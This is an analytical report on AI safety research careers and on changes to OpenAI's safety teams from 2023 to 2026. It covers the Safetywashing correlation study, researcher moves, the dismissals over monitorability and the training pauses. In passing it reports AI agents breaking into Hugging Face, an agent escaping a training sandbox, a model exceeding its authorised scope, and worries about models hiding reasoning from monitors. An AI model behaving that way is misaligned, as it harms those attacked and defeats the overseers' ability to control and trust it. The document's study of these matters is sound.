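Those rewards tempt researchers to safetywash, which means presenting an improvement in capabilities as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to detect this practice. For example, a lab might train a larger model that scores higher on a safety benchmark only because it is more capable. The lab can then announce a safer model without having done any safety research.

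Ren and colleagues began by measuring general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and *PC₁* is the list of weights, then:

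capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from 4.85 for a large Mixtral model to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

Next they compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

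ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks.

| Model | Rank on capability | Rank on benchmark A | Rank on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For benchmark A, the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. For benchmark B, they add up to 26, so the correlation is −30%. A lab could raise its score on benchmark A just by making its models more capable, but it would have to do something else to do well on B.

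Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences resembled benchmark A. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which a language model grades the answers, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. Ordinary capabilities benchmarks averaged 67.5%, so the alignment scores were about as closely tied to general capability as a typical capabilities test is. Both scores also rose with training compute, with correlations of 79.8% and 61.5%.

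Defenders of alignment research distinguish what a model can do from how easily people can direct it. A very capable model might still pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation, and a more capable one would then be more dangerous. Ren and colleagues answer that if such failures persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. That is a good objection to the benchmarks, but it doesn't refute the case for alignment research. Ren and colleagues also present the opposing argument that alignment has in practice come to mean satisfying business customers who want help with code and summaries.

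A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. The chat models included Llama 3 and others of its generation, so the percentages may differ for 2026 models. A high correlation shows that researchers could pass off capabilities work as safety work, but not that they do so knowingly or often. Many may sincerely believe that a more helpful model is a safer one. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability, which would make it easier for researchers to get credit for safety improvements that greater capability can't explain.

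Relabelling capabilities work as safety could have inflated the number of safety papers at conferences, especially in alignment training, which overlaps with ordinary post-training. But it can't account for most of the growth unless it is also common in other topics. Silva counted 398 papers on alignment training over the six years. Even if all 398 were capabilities work and had appeared in 2025, excluding them would leave safety's share that year at 4.4%, about nine times its share in 2020.

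## Which kind of work leads to better positions later?

Both kinds of work can lead to senior positions. The people who run research at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly became known for capabilities work, but that may only be because there are many more capabilities researchers. Several well-known people have moved between safety and capabilities, some more than once. Nobody seems to have followed comparable groups of safety and capabilities researchers to see who did better, so most career advice is based on expectations and a few famous examples.

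### What career advisers expect

In its review of jobs at leading AI labs as of 2023, 80,000 Hours calls these jobs one of the best ways to gain career capital in AI, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that help someone get later jobs. The labs are successful and growing fast, other employers respect them, and some of their jobs teach technical skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thinks career capital usually matters more early in a career than the direct effect of the work, because beginners probably won't do much good or harm.

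The review compares labs with other places to work but doesn't rank safety and capabilities jobs by the career capital they offer. Contacts and reputation come largely from the employer. An interpretability researcher and a pretraining researcher who leave Anthropic both have its name on their CVs, while someone who leaves a small non-profit doesn't. Skills depend more on the team. Few employers can afford very large training runs, so a pretraining researcher learns things that most safety researchers don't.

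80,000 Hours writes for people who want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, so it advises against some jobs that might help a career most. It tells readers to avoid work that makes training very large models more efficient, unless they are very confident that the lab is a force for good. It also warns that people can pick up their colleagues' opinions without hearing a good argument for them. So someone who joined a lab to prepare for safety work might lose interest in safety. 80,000 Hours suggests saving enough to live on for six to twelve months, so that people can afford to leave.

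80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities, and the 11 who replied gave a range of answers. It chose people whose views it knew to differ, so the split doesn't show how common each view is. The answers also don't show which job leads to a better one, because the question was about what people ought to do.

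### Whether junior researchers gain any influence

Critics of lab jobs doubt that new recruits will get much important information or have much say. They expect labs that fear leaks to share their most sensitive information only with senior researchers, and to restrict access further as the stakes rise. Some people already at the labs say privately that they would raise the alarm if they saw imminent danger, and a new recruit is unlikely to have better access than they do. The critics also doubt that labs are good places to learn, because they think labs offer little mentoring and anyone who can get a research job at one can probably do good research elsewhere.

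80,000 Hours thinks only very senior staff, or people likely to become very senior, can affect many specific decisions at an AI lab. But it thinks a good employee at any level can help make the lab's culture more careful, and that people take criticism more seriously when it comes from someone who does the job well.

If access depends on seniority, a researcher who cares about safety might do best to rise through capabilities work and use the influence later. That plan only makes sense if capabilities researchers get promoted faster and the researcher still cares about safety once senior. Faster promotion is plausible but unproven, and the warning about colleagues' opinions is a reason to doubt that the researcher's concern for safety would last. Access may also depend on the job as well as rank. A junior researcher who tests unreleased models for dangerous abilities could see results that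 a senior colleague on another project never does.

### What happened to eight researchers

The table follows eight people who have held senior jobs at OpenAI, seven of them in safety at some point. Fortune (2024) listed the eighth, John Schulman, among the safety researchers who had left.

| Researcher | Earlier role | Later roles |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Joint head of Superalignment at OpenAI, 2023 to May 2024 | Leads alignment researchers at Anthropic |
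| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI and joint head of Superalignment, to May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 |
| John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 | Anthropic, to early 2025; then Thinking Machines Lab, where he became chief scientist |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems at OpenAI, to 2024 | Co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to July 2026; then back to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI |
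| Aleksander Madry | Head of Preparedness at OpenAI, 2023 to July 2024 | AI reasoning at OpenAI, to May 2026; returned to work on safety, October 2026 |
| Johannes Heidecke | AI safety analyst at OpenAI, from 2021 | Head of safety systems, 2024 to July 2026; then left |
| Mia Glaese | Vice-president of research and head of alignment at OpenAI | Vice-president of research and safety, July 2026 |
| Saachi Jain | Leader of safety teams at OpenAI | Interim head of safety systems, July 2026 |

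These eight people are not a representative sample, because they are well known for having reached senior jobs and all of them worked at the same company. If a hundred people had started in junior safety jobs in 2021 and one had become head of a department, probably only that one would appear in a table like this. The table also has no comparison group of capabilities researchers who started at the same time.

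The list does show that safety work can lead to promotion within safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Heidecke rose from analyst to head of safety systems in about three years. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Glaese, who already led alignment, gained responsibility for the other safety teams in the reorganisation that preceded Heidecke's exit.

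Safety researchers can also move to another lab's safety team. Leike joined Anthropic's after he resigned from OpenAI, and Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's model policy team, later followed and now reports to him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Leike's public criticism of OpenAI evidently didn't stop a rival from giving him a senior job. It may even have helped, since Anthropic wants a reputation for safety.

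### Who becomes chief scientist or head of research

The most senior research posts have mainly gone to people from capabilities work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, both rose by building models. So did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who is known for his work on scaling.

Three examples are too few to show that labs prefer capabilities researchers. If safety researchers make up 10% of the research staff and a lab ignores field when choosing leaders, the chance that three leadership posts all go to capabilities researchers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Showing a preference would require evidence that safety researchers become leaders less often than their numbers and experience would predict.

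Sutskever and Schulman are also poor evidence that safety work leads to top positions. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist before he helped lead Superalignment. Schulman was an OpenAI co-founder known for his work on reinforcement learning long before he became chief scientist at Thinking Machines (Built In, *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*). He joined the start-up after a short stay at Anthropic (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*).

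Weng is a better example, because she went from running a safety department to co-founding a company that trains its own models. But she had five co-founders, including Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, so investors weren't backing her safety record alone. Another safety specialist, the interpretability researcher Christopher Olah, co-founded Anthropic.

### What founders can raise

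Famous researchers can now raise very large sums. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 "neolabs", new companies that put research ahead of quick sales. They were founded over two years and raised $23 billion in total, an average of about $793 million each. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

The average is misleading because a few companies raised far more than the rest. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, had reportedly raised $8 billion in total, and Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion. If the count includes all of that money, these two companies received 43% of it, and the other 27 raised an average of about $481 million each. The count also doesn't show how many researchers tried to start a company but failed to find investors.

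Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a new company that presents itself as focused on safety. According to Singh, its website describes its only product as "a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that surpasses people at a wide range of intellectual tasks without escaping their control. But the company also plans to advance capabilities, so its $8 billion isn't all for safety work in the sense used here. Thinking Machines describes its purpose as building AI that extends human will and judgement, which is closer to promising usefulness than safety. Singh also mentions Conjecture, a start-up that does alignment research, and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a non-profit, but gives no funding figures for them.

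Investors seem to be paying for Sutskever's reputation. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* notes that his company had neither published research nor released a product when Nvidia invested in it. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) attributes the $5 billion figure to Reuters. NVIDIA (2026) calls the investment "substantial" and expects it, along with access to new chips, to increase Safe Superintelligence's computing power tenfold. Most safety researchers who leave a lab lose nearly all their compute, but a founder this famous can buy more. Sutskever built much of that fame on capabilities work, so a safety researcher without such a record shouldn't expect similar offers.

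Founding a company isn't always the better position, either. By May 2026, 13 of Thinking Machines' 42 founding members had left, including three of its six co-founders, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. In July, Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave. She said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before, and that her health couldn't take the stress and workload. According to Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026), the company had raised $2 billion only a year earlier.

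People who leave a lab to start a company can often return. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup*, 2026). For researchers in such demand, a failed or unhappy start-up is therefore less of a career risk than it would be in most industries.

### Moving between safety and capabilities

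Many skills are useful in both kinds of work. A researcher who trains models to be honest and one who trains them to write better code both design reward signals, build tests and work out why a run has failed. Some specialities transfer less well. An expert in how criminals might misuse biology would have to learn a new profession to work on pretraining, and a pretraining engineer would have much the same problem moving into threat modelling.

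Job advertisements suggest that capabilities teams accept some safety researchers. Many safety engineers could meet the modest requirements of Anthropic's reinforcement learning engineering job. OpenAI's training team would like applicants to have contributed to a major training run, which these engineers may never have had the chance to do. For capabilities researchers who want to move into safety, OpenAI prefers safety experience for its work on frontier risks, but METR has a hiring shortage that they could help ease.

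Madry has moved in both directions. In July 2024 OpenAI transferred him from Preparedness to research on reasoning. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* says he was removed from a top safety job, whereas an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters (2024) that he would have a bigger role in the research organisation. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can weaken a safety team by promoting its leader. The transfer shows that OpenAI considered a head of safety testing suitable for important capabilities research. But he was an unusual candidate, because he was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had directed a machine learning centre there.

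Madry left OpenAI in May 2026, intending to work on how AI could transform businesses, and announced his return on 19 October, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). He said that AI progress had changed and that safety now had to be a central priority. Pachocki had asked him to come back. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) links the timing to Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its highest level of cybersecurity risk. Madry's earlier Preparedness experience had become more valuable because the danger that Preparedness was meant to measure had grown. His two years in reasoning research apparently did not harm his safety career, and may have helped it.

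Weng's return to OpenAI is harder to interpret. She now works on using AI models to build better ones (recursive self-improvement), which is mainly capabilities work. She had just spent more than a year at a company that was building a model, so OpenAI may have hired her more for that experience than for her safety work.

All these people were well known before they moved. A junior safety researcher applying to a pretraining team doesn't have that reputation, and no lab appears to publish how often such applications succeed.

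### Whether labs keep their safety staff

No lab seems to publish retention figures by team either. Lists of departures are a poor substitute because departure rates also depend on team size. Fortune named eight researchers, including Schulman, who left OpenAI in 2024 around the time of Sutskever's and Leike's resignations. If eight people leave a safety group of 30, the departure rate is about 27%, the same as if 80 people leave a capabilities group of 300. Journalists may also cover safety researchers' resignations more because those resignations raise questions about the company's conduct.

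Labs struggle to keep capabilities researchers too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic, and that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left. Besides money, the researchers it describes want computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to choose their technical approach.

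Useful retention data would record when people joined each team, when they left and where they went. They would have to include transfers within a company, because OpenAI's safety side lost its leader when Madry moved to reasoning in 2024, even though he stayed at the company. They would also have to separate resignations from dismissals, because a safety researcher who leaves to run another safety team has a very different career from one who is fired. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi mentions that OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

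### How automated research would change the choice

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, more than three years before someone who began a five-year PhD in the autumn of 2026 would finish. The target may slip, and an automated researcher might still need people to direct it. But even a moderate chance of success makes long training less attractive, because researchers may not have the decades to benefit from it that much career advice assumes.

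Suppose one job leads to a useful position after one year, and another plan leads to a better position after four. Each year there is a probability *h* that automation makes both positions worthless, and until then each keeps the same value from year to year. To be worth waiting for, the later position must be at least this many times as valuable per year as the earlier one:

1 ÷ (1 − *h*)³

| Chance of automation each year | Chance that the later position still has value after four years | How many times as valuable it must be |
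|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 32% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 6% | 8 |

A researcher who thinks automation is far off can reasonably spend four years preparing for a somewhat better job, but one who expects it soon should take a useful job now unless the better one would be several times as valuable.

According to Axios, some capabilities researchers think they will be paid this much for their expertise for only a short time. They therefore have a reason to take the largest offer, which will often be for capabilities work, and to get shares before a company goes public.

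Automating research with AI agents could help or hurt safety careers. Agents can't yet measure their own progress on much of alignment, such as judging whether an automated researcher has hidden a mistake, so labs may need people for that work longer than for capabilities goals that are easy to score. Labs might then want more safety researchers and fewer capabilities researchers. But if agents learn to do most alignment research too, experience will mainly help people who already have the authority to decide what the agents work on and whether to trust the results.

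The plan most at risk of failing is to build a reputation in capabilities for several years and then switch to safety. It depends on the researcher getting promoted and still wanting to work on safety, and on safety teams still needing human researchers by then. If research is automated in 2028, a researcher who had planned to switch in 2030 would have spent the years before that helping to automate it sooner.

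## Has the standing of safety staff at OpenAI risen or fallen since 2023?

Safety staff at OpenAI probably have more power to delay a model than they had in 2023, but they have less job security and more layers of management between them and the chief executive. OpenAI has closed three teams that worked on safety or on the company's long-term direction, and it disputes a report that it closed a fourth. In August 2026 it paused some of its training over safety for the first time. The pause followed a serious accident, so it is harder to tell how much credit safety staff deserve for it.

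### The end of Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team had about as much standing as a safety team could have. Its co-leader Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, and the company had just pledged 20% of its compute to aligning superintelligent AI. Later that year OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the plan for a dedicated team to oversee the technical work. The framework set one danger threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further, so on paper a bad test result could stop development as well as a launch.

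The team's position weakened after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that three board members who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work, lost their seats. Sutskever was rarely seen afterward. In May 2024, he and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into its wider research teams.

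When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. His statement is weak evidence that he disagreed with Leike, because OpenAI's exit agreements still threatened the shares of people who criticised it.

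The number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI fell from about 30 to about 16 during 2024, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there. He told Goldman that people had given up one by one. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI's risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

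Kokotajlo's figures are one critic's estimate, given after he had left OpenAI. They exclude people who worked on the safety of existing products. OpenAI has published no comparable count since, but in 2026 it advertised at least five kinds of safety research job, so the number has probably recovered. Capabilities teams have presumably grown too, and nobody outside the company can say whether they have grown faster than the safety teams.

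OpenAI also built formal routes for safety concerns to reach its board. In May 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical decisions, and that August it gave a board seat to Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security. By 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to both the company's leaders and the committee. Researchers in 2025 had a clearer official path to the board than in 2023, but they no longer had a colleague on it.

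### Two smaller teams and a longer reporting line

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. In February 2026 OpenAI also closed Mission Alignment, a small team meant to keep the company's work in line with its mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

Neither team mainly trained or tested models, so closing them probably did little direct harm to technical safety research. But it was their members' job to question where the company was heading. Alignment researchers can still do that, but their job doesn't require it.

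In spring 2026 Altman told staff that he would stop directly overseeing the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising money and building data centres, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. Intelligibberish is a minor site, so the claim deserves some caution, but it fits what happened next. In July Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

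Glaese already led alignment, so the merger gave someone from safety a senior job in research, but it left the safety teams without a leader whose only responsibility was safety.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the report, OpenAI divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with one person responsible for biological risk and another for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company was reportedly streamlining before a stock market listing.

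OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that senior people are in charge of separate risks. They differ mainly on whether those people still make up a team. This could matter a good deal because dangers can combine. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research might be able to steal computing power and use it to improve itself, even though neither specialist would find it alarming in their own tests. Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together, while OpenAI's answer implies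 that Jain does.

One manager can do that job if she has the time and some staff who work across all the risks. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by saying how many people worked on Preparedness before and after July, and whether anyone under Jain still writes a combined assessment of each new model. Until it does, the safest conclusion is that the dedicated team it promised in 2023 is now more dispersed.

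### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three cared about monitorability, people's ability to see what a model is thinking. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out its steps in a chain of thought, which a person or another program can read to catch signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI staff read these chains of thought to investigate how, in July, hundreds of the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

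In the summer, some people at AI companies discussed new model designs that would reason for longer but write less down. Balesni and colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. He discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. He also says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was also in contact with Greenblatt, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help with its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that inquiry.

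On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

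OpenAI says the researchers it dismissed broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express (2026), it said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

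The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had done it and put nothing in writing. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unclear.

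OpenAI fired all three on the same day, which fits either account, since they shared a concern about monitorability but had also come under suspicion in the same investigation. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. The researchers may also have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against them because they had been troublesome. The best test would be how OpenAI treated capabilities staff who did the same thing. Korbak says disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, and the investigators interviewed other employees too. If some of those employees had also discussed work on Signal but kept their jobs, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

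The dismissals make safety jobs at OpenAI less secure, whatever the reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. Safety staff have more reason to worry about unclear rules than capabilities staff, because many safety jobs involve working with outside evaluators, whom a pretraining engineer rarely needs to speak to. On 8 October the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee that the freedom to work with independent experts without fear was itself a safety mechanism. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would protect researchers even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely true.

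### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, including Astra's. In an essay that thezvi quotes at length, he wrote that the AI companies were not nearly careful enough, and that better rules wouldn't suffice without a change of culture.

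His main complaint was about expertise. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing nuclear reactors from melting down. He wants labs to have several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster, and to hire people who already know how to build such protections. He also thinks that before labs build more capable models, they should have the new science needed to ensure those models behave well when nobody is watching.

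Robinson is a valuable witness because he wrote the company's rules and doesn't seem to expect AI to cause human extinction. He also left after the training pauses of August and September, which evidently hadn't convinced him the culture was changing. He could see how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, but not necessarily everything its security engineers were doing.

Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment and was still at OpenAI, publicly called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". He said practices that had worked for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. So at least one well-known employee felt able to agree with a whistleblower in public, although a junior researcher might not feel as safe.

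Brundage agreed with Robinson too. He regretted helping to popularise iterative deployment, the policy of releasing models step by step to learn from their use, because he thought it had given companies an excuse to release products with flaws they already knew about. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that the policy had been a great success. If Brundage is right, the safety staff's problem was that they lacked the power to hold models back until someone fixed the known flaws.

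The state of California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these claims.

### The pause in August

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. The big run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

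The two-week pause in AI training was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Forkast quotes Glaese as saying in August that the company was "very far" from running normally again.

But a company may stop work after an accident even if its safety staff have little standing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for slowing down, which tells us more about the staff's influence. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and Astra had played no part in the attack. So a risk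 assessment did affect training, as OpenAI had promised in the framework in 2023, although nobody can tell how long it would have paused without the accident.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then decided to rewrite its safety framework, introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, and devote more compute to understanding how its models reason. Earlier safeguards should give safety staff more influence, since they can object to a plan before the company has paid for the training run. But the rewrite could also weaken the commitment to pause.

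### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The meeting followed resignations and public warnings by researchers, including some from other companies. Later that month an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. As in August, the pause can't be credited entirely to safety staff, because it followed a containment failure.

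OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of safety staff's influence. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company had planned to release the model in October, but it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter commentary, says that the company dropped the release after its own researchers raised concerns. The warning came before any customer had used the model. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, since another public incident so soon after Hugging Face could have been very damaging.

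The delay seems to have been short. Thezvi's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI had released newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. The researchers' warning produced a safer product if OpenAI had corrected the behaviour by then, but only delayed a release by a few weeks if OpenAI had just lowered its standard. Testing both newer models on the test that GPT-6.1 failed would show which happened.

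### Outside assessors and Altman's essay

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

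The assessors could strengthen OpenAI's safety staff, because executives will find it harder to ignore a problem that an independent report also describes. But Apollo can't publish information that comes only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. OpenAI can also ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic, which had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

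On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

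To measure progress, the essay suggests using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and there are *N* words, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity can show that a model is becoming more capable, but not whether it is hiding anything. Labs would need separate evidence that they can monitor the model, and much of it would have to come from safety researchers. If other labs accepted the proposal, those researchers would gain a good deal of power over what their companies could train.

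At present, OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* gives them no such power. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The essay also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common standards partly because it lost ground to competitors when it paused alone in September. That is a reasonable argument, but OpenAI could also use it as an excuse for not pausing alone again.

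OpenAI proposed making monitoring the first threshold two months after it dismissed three researchers who worked on monitorability. It had supported that research before, and said in October that it agreed with the researchers that the work was important. Its support for the idea evidently did not protect the people who argued for it.

### How the events compare

In this table, "up" and "down" show the likely effect of each event on the standing of safety staff. A dash means the event had no clear effect.

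| Date | Event | Reporting line | Headcount | Compute | Power to delay | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Superalignment begins | Up | Up | Up, but only promised | – | – |
| Late 2023 | Preparedness Framework | – | Up | – | Up | – |
| May 2024 | Superalignment ends | Down | Down | Down | – | – |
| May 2024 | Safety and Security Committee | Up | – | – | Up slightly | – |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness ends | Down | Down slightly | – | – | – |
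| February 2026 | Mission Alignment ends | Down | – | – | – | – |
| July 2026 | Safety merges with research | Disputed | – | – | Disputed | – |
| July 2026 | Preparedness work divided | Disputed | – | – | Disputed | – |
| August 2026 | First training pause | – | – | Up | Up | – |
| September 2026 | Second pause, GPT-6.1 shelved | – | – | Up | Up | – |
| October 2026 | Three dismissals | – | Down slightly | – | – | Down |
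| November 2026 | Assessors and essay | – | – | – | Up, but mostly promised | – |

Counting the entries in each column would be misleading, because one shelved model may matter more than several changes to the organisation chart. The August and September compute entries reflect OpenAI's plan for more research into how models reason and the shift of 5–10% of its compute towards safety.

The public should care most about the safety staff's power to delay, which in the autumn of 2026 was the greatest it had been since OpenAI published its framework. Someone deciding whether to take a job there also has to consider security, which was worse in October than at any time since the exit agreements.

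### Whether joining safety to research weakens it

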